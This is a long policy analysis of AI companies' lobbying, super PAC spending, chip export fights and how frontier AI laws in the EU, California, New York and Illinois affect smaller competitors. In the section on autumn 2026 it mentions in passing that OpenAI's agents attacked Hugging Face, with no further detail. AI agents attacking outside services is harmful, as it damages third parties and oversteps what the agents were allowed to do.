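In September 2022 OpenAI sent European Union officials a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act. The company argued that GPT-3, then one of its main products, was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that would have carried strict legal duties. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in June 2023, five weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to require licenses for powerful AI models.

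### Licensing in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

Unlike some earlier drafts, the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so nobody can say how much difference OpenAI's paper made.

Altman had asked the Senate to license models above some level of capability, which mostly meant models that nobody had built yet. The European drafts would have imposed costs on a product OpenAI was already selling. A cynical company would want light rules now and strict ones later, but so would one that honestly thought GPT-3 was harmless and its successors might not be. The paper shows only that OpenAI didn't support every proposed regulation, though many readers took the story as proof that Altman's public appeal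 was a show.

Altman also complained about the Act in public. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. By May 2025 he had publicly changed his mind about licensing, telling another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

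### Who supported which bill

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first real test of these positions in the United States. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, warning that engineers could leave California and arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against it.

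Anthropic's position was less clear. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes that would have weakened it, such as dropping a proposed new state agency and stopping the state from suing before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of these requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

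Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, even though his company xAI would have had to comply with it. His support seems to go against his interests, but he was suing OpenAI at the time and may not have minded a law that burdened it. Supporters outside the companies also had conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a start-up that tests AI models for safety and could have gained customers if the bill became law. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out.

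The next California bill, SB 53, was milder. It requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic backed it, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Anthropic had to change little to comply, because it was already publishing a safety policy voluntarily. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to similar European or federal commitments. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 without giving OpenAI quite what it had asked for.

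In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which put similar duties on frontier developers. Jack Clark said in June 2025 that Anthropic had taken no position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. David Sacks made the same complaint about Anthropic four months later. The bill's Senate sponsor answered Clark that he had written it to exempt small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul narrowed the bill before signing it in December 2025. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed version.

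Many companies would have preferred to stop the states from legislating at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That spring, a clause in President Trump's main budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, in that winter's defence bill, also failed, so Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

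Legal liability divided the companies again in 2026. Wired reported in April that OpenAI had testified for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. Anthropic opposed the bill. California's SB 813 originally offered developers some protection in court if a private body had certified them. Its main promoter was Fathom, a non-profit, rather than an AI company. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have the state register AI auditors. Firms that sell audits would gain from either California bill, as AI companies would from protection against lawsuits.

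The table lists the companies and investors that took a side on the main measures. A company listed on the left did not necessarily support every clause.

| Measure | Favoured the restriction | Opposed it or wanted it weaker |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for powerful models (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | IBM, Andreessen Horowitz |
| EU duties on general-purpose models (2022–23) | None of the companies named here | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
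| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Letting states regulate AI (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted other commitments to count instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
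| Full liability for AI catastrophes in Illinois (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to China (2025–26) | Anthropic | Nvidia |

Anthropic opposed or tried to soften fewer of these measures than OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft did. But most of its support came after 2024, and SB 1047, the one bill here that it helped to weaken, was the strictest state bill in the table.

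### What the lobbying reports reveal

Companies write letters about bills knowing that the public can read them. Private meetings would be better evidence of what they want, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took there. Federal law requires them to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects their lobbyists discussed.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in Washington, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was the company's highest reported total for a quarter. The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the $7.5 million in the headline comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog. Infobae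 attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those methods make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it isn't obvious how they would add $1.7 million to the total, so the lower figure is safer.

By either count, spending has grown quickly. Nvidia spent more than three times as much on lobbying in that one quarter as in all of 2024. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. By the end of the third quarter, Anthropic had spent $5.64 million for the year and OpenAI $3.75 million. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

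Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google usually spends over $3 million a quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Some of that money went to issues unrelated to AI safety, such as taxes and children's use of social media.

The subjects in the reports give some idea of each company's priorities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed chip exports, children's safety online, and a bill that would make data centre owners pay for the electricity costs they cause. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, safety oversight, tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia's lobbyists discussed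 export controls and competition policy, among other things.

OpenAI has lobbied Congress on antitrust, although its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said that the company needs no waiver just to discuss safety with its rivals. OpenAI may have wanted more certainty about the law, or protection for exchanging information about more than safety. It may also have raised the subject before Lehane settled on his position. The lobbying report lists the subject but not what OpenAI requested, so it doesn't show which explanation, if any, is correct.

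Anthropic spent almost as much on lobbying as Nvidia in the third quarter while publicly asking for binding rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. That overstates what the lobbying reports show, and it is even less accurate for the 2026 elections.

### Two networks of super PACs

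An American super PAC may raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. The first large one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later to support candidates who favoured stricter rules.

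OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), the company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, that Brockman and his wife had donated as private citizens, and that it neither directed the group nor knew how it operated. This may all be true, but a company's president has a financial interest in its future even when he donates his own money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the Brockmans' political donations for the whole election cycle at $50 million and those of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million. Both sums include donations to causes other than Leading the Future and went mostly to Republicans.

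Anthropic's payments are also only indirectly connected to elections. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the Public First super PACs. Anthropic (2026) stated that the money could fund only public education and policy work, not efforts to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the recipient of the February gift as a group "backing congressional candidates". The network does back candidates, but that was not the purpose Anthropic gave for the money.

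The restriction matters less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has $40 million from ordinary donors and wants to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can spend its original $40 million on elections, doubling its election spending while still complying with the restriction. Around the time of Anthropic's first gift, Public First Action launched advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Briefly's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. As a senator, Blackburn had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws.

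Public First Action also had large sources of money besides Anthropic. By the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given at most 25% of that. Its staff also gave their own money to the network's super PAC. Amodei donated $1 million and several employees donated a combined $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

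*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report NDTV Profit published after the November vote, gives the fullest account of what the two networks got for their money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
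| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules therefore spent more, at least in this contest. Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million, so it could have spent far more. Meta also ran its own super PACs for state elections, and the New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million on them. Including Meta, the side that wanted light regulation probably had more money.

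Federal records show only part of Leading the Future's spending. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. It also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't answer reporters' questions about it.

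The largest fight was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the June primary, although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Attacking him for writing an AI law may still have discouraged other legislators from doing the same. But Bores thinks the attacks drew attention to the issue, and OpenAI employees objected to them so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

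After June both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Their success rates are therefore nearly meaningless, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. It did try to influence the Senate race in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

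Donations did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician who sided with the donors risked losing votes. Sam Peltzman's version of capture theory would predict this outcome when the public is paying attention.

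Opponents of regulation don't need to win many elections, though. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that keeps 41 senators from supporting a bill can block it even if the other 59 are in favor. Supporters have to win over both chambers and the president, so spending to block a bill is probably more effective, dollar for dollar, than spending to pass one.

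### Chips for China

The dispute over selling advanced chips to China is unusual because both sides' commercial motives are clear. Nvidia makes the chips and loses sales under export limits. Anthropic, which wants tighter limits, competes with Chinese developers who need the chips to train models.

When chips are scarce, Anthropic also gains because the processors Nvidia can't sell to Chinese companies become available to other buyers, and Anthropic needs enormous numbers of them. The shortage also reduces Nvidia's losses, since other customers will buy those chips. Nvidia's bigger worry is that Chinese companies will turn to Huawei or other domestic makers and may not come back if the limits end.

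Amodei's November essay backed three bills that would tighten the limits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies them as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, one would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, and lawmakers were negotiating in early December over whether to add the proposals to a defence bill that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation threatens Anthropic's business wherever it happens.

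Each company describes its policy as good for the United States. Anthropic argues that chips would help an authoritarian government build dangerous AI first. Nvidia argues that limits weaken American influence over the technology the world uses and encourage China to develop its own chip industry. Either could be right, depending on facts unrelated to anyone's profits, such as how quickly Chinese manufacturers can learn to make competitive chips.

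Anthropic takes some risk in publicly demanding limits on Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia is one of its suppliers and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Anthropic also stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would lose it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Both actions suggest that Anthropic is sincere, but it also stood to gain if the limits held back its Chinese rivals, and that gain could easily be worth more than the lost sales. Nvidia has given up nothing comparable, though it wouldn't have needed to even if it fully believed its own argument.

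### What the companies asked for in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. This was a change from 2025, when Altman warned against government approval of new models. The call came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by then the company could expect Congress to act.

Twenty days later the White House produced a voluntary agreement instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Several of the signatories had opposed state laws that carried penalties, and their willingness to sign this accord suggests that it requires little of them.

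Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal office that tests AI models, told the Associated Press at the time, in an article that ran in the Los Angeles Times, that the companies were offering to set their own audit standards and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from that office. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the organisations that companies might choose, so he wasn't arguing for his employer's commercial advantage. His complaint applied to almost everything the companies had proposed by September, but it applies much less to what Amodei proposed at the end of November.

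In an essay on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles he wants a federal law to follow. Diario TI gives the details.

- Frontier developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block those that were too dangerous.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
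- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Much of this would hurt Anthropic, but the waiting period might not help its competitors catch up. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 January and its closest rival finishes a similar one on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, the first company can start using its model for development on 1 April and the second on 30 May, so the first is still two months ahead. However, the leading company would also be the first to reach any capability limit, and so the first that a regulator could stop.

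Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be a minimum which states may exceed in most areas. He has held this position since he fought the ban on state laws in 2025, although it could make compliance harder for Anthropic, because any company operating nationally would find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty. Start-ups might struggle even more with fifty sets of rules because they have fewer lawyers, and their investors use this argument to support a single national law. But a national law that overrides state laws could also be much weaker than they are, which would benefit every AI company.

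A few hours later, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman wrote separately that this was a high-level idea and that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

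OpenAI's statement describes standards that AI companies would agree on among themselves, and it gives governments no particular role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the statement doesn't specify who would check that companies respected the limits or what would happen if one didn't. Twelve weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. OpenAI asks less of the state in the later statement, though the two positions are compatible, since companies could agree on standards and Congress could then enforce them.

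OpenAI also proposed the measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from models reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its own scores with internal code that outsiders can't check. A neutral drafter would hesitate to base a limit on perplexity. The choice doesn't look like a trick to favour OpenAI, though, because Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, and OpenAI is publishing scores that its competitors could find useful.

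Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined the call for limits the same day (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Their appeals also followed an election in which voters punished candidates close to the AI industry. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. As with the September warnings, the timing fits both sincere and commercial motives.

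### One industry interest, or several?

A single shared interest in regulation can't explain how AI companies have lobbied. Two networks with money from the industry spent about $23 million fighting over one seat in the House of Representatives, and Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on liability in Illinois. The companies have sometimes agreed. Nearly all of them accepted a voluntary accord, and most of the largest opposed SB 1047. They would probably all like some protection from antitrust law.

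Differences in how the companies make money explain more about their positions. Nvidia sells chips, so it opposes limits on selling them. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many small companies and opposes duties with a high fixed cost. Meta gave away its models for years, and SB 1047 could have made it responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic sells closed models to businesses partly on its reputation for safety, which is worth more when the law requires safety from everyone. We could have predicted each company's position fairly well from its business, but that doesn't prove that money determined the position, because people who worry about AI also tend to start or join companies like Anthropic.

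OpenAI is the hardest to explain this way. It asked for licences in 2023, fought state rules in 2024 and 2025, and asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026. One theory is that a company's stance on regulation changes with its place in the market. In May 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licence would have been a useful barrier to competitors. By 2025 it faced strong rivals, including Chinese developers whom an American licensing agency couldn't have slowed, so a licence looked more like a burden. The theory doesn't easily explain the 2026 request, because OpenAI's lead was no more secure than in 2025.

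The history of meat inspection suggests another explanation. Patrick Newman argued that the Chicago packers supported a law once they saw that Congress would probably pass one, because they wanted to influence what it contained. OpenAI had good reasons to expect regulation in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and senators were eager to act, and again in the autumn of 2026. In 2025, with a president who opposed new AI rules, it had much less reason to propose any. If this is right, OpenAI's appeals for regulation are better evidence of how likely it thought regulation was than of how dangerous AI is.

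Anthropic has moved toward supporting stricter regulation. In 2024 it asked California to remove the power to sue before any harm occurred, and by 2026 it wanted federal regulators to be able to block a model in advance. Amodei says this is because the models have become much more dangerous. But Anthropic also grew from a challenger into one of the leaders over the same period, and strict rules tend to suit leaders. Both explanations fit what Anthropic did. They would predict different behavior if it fell behind, because a company that wanted rules only to protect its lead would then start asking for weaker ones.

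## Whether AI rules shut out smaller competitors

Sacks warned that start-ups couldn't afford the rules Anthropic wants. Congress hasn't passed those rules. But the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, so we can check which companies those laws burden.

### What the four laws require

The three American laws share much of their wording. Under the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. The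 EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
| **Threshold for heavier duties** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
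| **Heavier duties** | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan, summarise risk assessments | Same as California, plus register and help pay for the regulator | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| **Lighter duties** | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | A short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | A short report; incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York |
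| **Small firms** | Simpler ways to comply, but no exemption | Exempt from heavier duties | Exempt from heavier duties; academic research at the state's universities wholly exempt | Exempt from heavier duties |
| **Open-weight models** | Exempt from some documents, unless above 10²⁵ FLOP | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |
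| **Companies above the threshold** | About a dozen by mid-2025 | Probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Probably the same five | Probably the same five |

The last row is partly inference, because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Mistral, a French company far smaller than its American rivals, probably made one of them.

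A company with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties under the California law, even if it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts, such as the languages the model can produce and any limits on its use. It must also report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the civil fines in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could neglect most of these duties without risking a fine under either law.

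The state laws also require fairly little of large companies. Each company writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. New York originally set its fines ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". If the hazard is as large as the companies claim, these laws are more likely to be examples of capture that weakens rules than of capture that keeps competitors out.

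One clause in New York's act could still favour the biggest companies. The state will charge large developers for the regulator's expenses in "pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't specify what the shares are based on. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $600 million and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Shares based on revenue would remove the difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. The department could use that power to decide how the shares are calculated, but it could also use it to add burdens.

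### What compliance costs

Published estimates for these duties are scarce, and the best-known figures concern other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for a high-risk AI product, such as software that screens job applicants. Maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. The Commission was promoting the law at the time, so these figures may be low. Economists working for California's attorney general estimated in 2019 that the state's privacy law would initially cost a firm with fewer than 20 employees $50,000 and a firm with more than 500 employees $2 million. Larger firms would pay more in total, but a firm with 10,000 employees would pay much less per employee than a firm with ten.

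Training a frontier model costs far more than this. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models they studied.

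Setting up a €330,000 compliance system would cost a start-up with $4 million in annual revenue nearly a tenth of that revenue. But it would add only about 0.3% to the cost of a $140 million training run, and a start-up that small can't train such a model unless investors pay for it.

Two hypothetical companies each spend $280 million to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One has $600 million in revenue, so it has to meet all the duties. If it hires ten people at $400,000 each and pays $1 million for an audit, it spends $5 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. The other has $60 million in revenue and spends $200,000 on the lighter duties, or 0.3%. Without the revenue threshold, it would have to spend the same $5 million, or 8%. A company that trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under the three state laws, but it would face the heavier European duties if it sold the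 model in Europe.

The cost of computing therefore keeps out far more companies than the cost of compliance. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* observes that a handful of firms increasingly control the data and chips that AI needs, and warns of "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Guardrails would shut out newcomers only if they added noticeably to what a newcomer already pays for chips, and those in the American laws do not.

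Complying still costs some companies more than others. The major developers already had safety plans when California passed its law, while a company that grows past $500 million has to build the same systems from scratch. This is a mild case of raising rivals' costs, since it affects only companies that are already large by most standards.

### What the thresholds miss

As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. If the price fell by 30% a year, the $140 million run would cost about $24 million after five years. Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover firms that can't comply. This is a bigger danger in the EU than in the American states, where the revenue threshold would still exempt most of those firms from the heavier duties.

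The threshold can also become too lax, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2025, Ball estimated the improvement at around 400% a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model in two years with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The law would then exempt models as dangerous as those it was written for. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. Similarly, a 2025 federal bill would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update. Requiring a vote stops an agency from extending the law to small firms on its own, but it also makes the law slower to keep up with the technology.

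Ball adds that many early thresholds missed models that learned to reason step by step through extra training after the main run. The American laws count that extra training but don't mention the computation behind a model whose outputs are used to train another. A company could therefore use this method, called distillation, to make a capable model while staying under the threshold. Mondaq reports that New York's original act also covered some cheaper models with abilities similar to a frontier model's, if the computation cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped that clause when it aligned the act with California's.

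The original New York act also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. The switch to revenue protects start-ups, but it also exempts rich companies that don't sell anything yet. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. It would be exempt from the heavier state duties no matter how powerful a model it trained. The federal framework that Anthropic proposed would cover such companies by including any that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would also cover the start-ups most likely to challenge Anthropic. A neutral drafter might well include the same clause, because a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its models safer.

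Sacks worried about firms that only adapt someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, so a start-up that makes small changes to an existing model probably doesn't count. Illinois's wording is less clear, but there too a start-up under the revenue threshold would have only the lighter duties. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 make a company responsible for a modified model only if the changes took more than a third of the computation used for the original. The rules could still burden start-ups indirectly, for instance if a large developer raised its prices or required customers by contract to monitor how people use the model.

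Open-weight developers can test a model before publishing it, but they can't monitor or recall the copies afterwards, and exemptions for small firms don't solve this problem. The state laws mostly require things these developers can do, such as assessing risks before release, but reporting incidents is harder. New York's governor agreed that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unconnected party had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

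Some federal proposals would be much harder on open-weight developers. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress introduced legislation that would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so applying this requirement to published models would in effect ban their release. Legislators should debate it as a ban, which might be justified if a model could help someone cause a disaster.

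### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a technology law that may have helped large firms. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and gives small firms only narrow relief from its requirements.

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law took effect. One week afterwards, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%.

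That figure comes from a standard index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. For example, three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest leaves and the others end up with 60% and 40%, the score rises to 5,200. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase the economists found. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

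Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. That estimate doesn't count any gain in privacy. The study relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes at Google in the same months may explain part of the fall.

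The app study has little relevance to the state AI laws, because most of the developers who left were tiny, and those laws exempt tiny firms. It is more relevant to the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that train large models. It would be highly relevant to an AI law that covered everyone who builds a product with AI.

The vendor study applies better to AI. Small vendors lost business partly because their customers dropped them, perhaps to avoid legal trouble or because a familiar name seemed safer. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might similarly prefer a company with a published safety plan and an outside audit, even though the law doesn't require either from smaller competitors. Exempting small companies from the rules can't prevent this, but offering them a cheaper, voluntary audit might help. If the audited products are safer, the hospital is right to prefer them.

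### Licences and the power to block a model

Of the stronger proposals, licensing would protect incumbents most, because a newcomer can't sell anything until officials approve. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would lose $30 million during a six-month wait for a licence, while an established company could keep selling its older models.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce much of the RAISE Act, has already tried licensing a new technology. In 2015 it began requiring licences for cryptocurrency businesses. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving the state, and another exchange, Bitstamp, put the cost of its application at roughly $100,000. The system kept out harmless small companies, but it also kept out the large exchange FTX, which had no New York licence when it collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars.

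Legislators could make a licence less useful to incumbents by letting officials refuse one only on safety grounds. When Congress began licensing airlines in 1938, those already flying got licences automatically, while newcomers had to show that the public needed their service. Established airlines could therefore oppose a newcomer by arguing that there were already enough flights. An AI licensing law could rule out that argument, hold models already on sale to the same standard as new ones, and give officials a deadline for each decision. The most effective change would be to require a licence only for models above a certain level of danger, so that most start-ups would never need one.

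New York and Illinois already forbid large developers to operate frontier models without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and developers don't have to prove that their models are safe.

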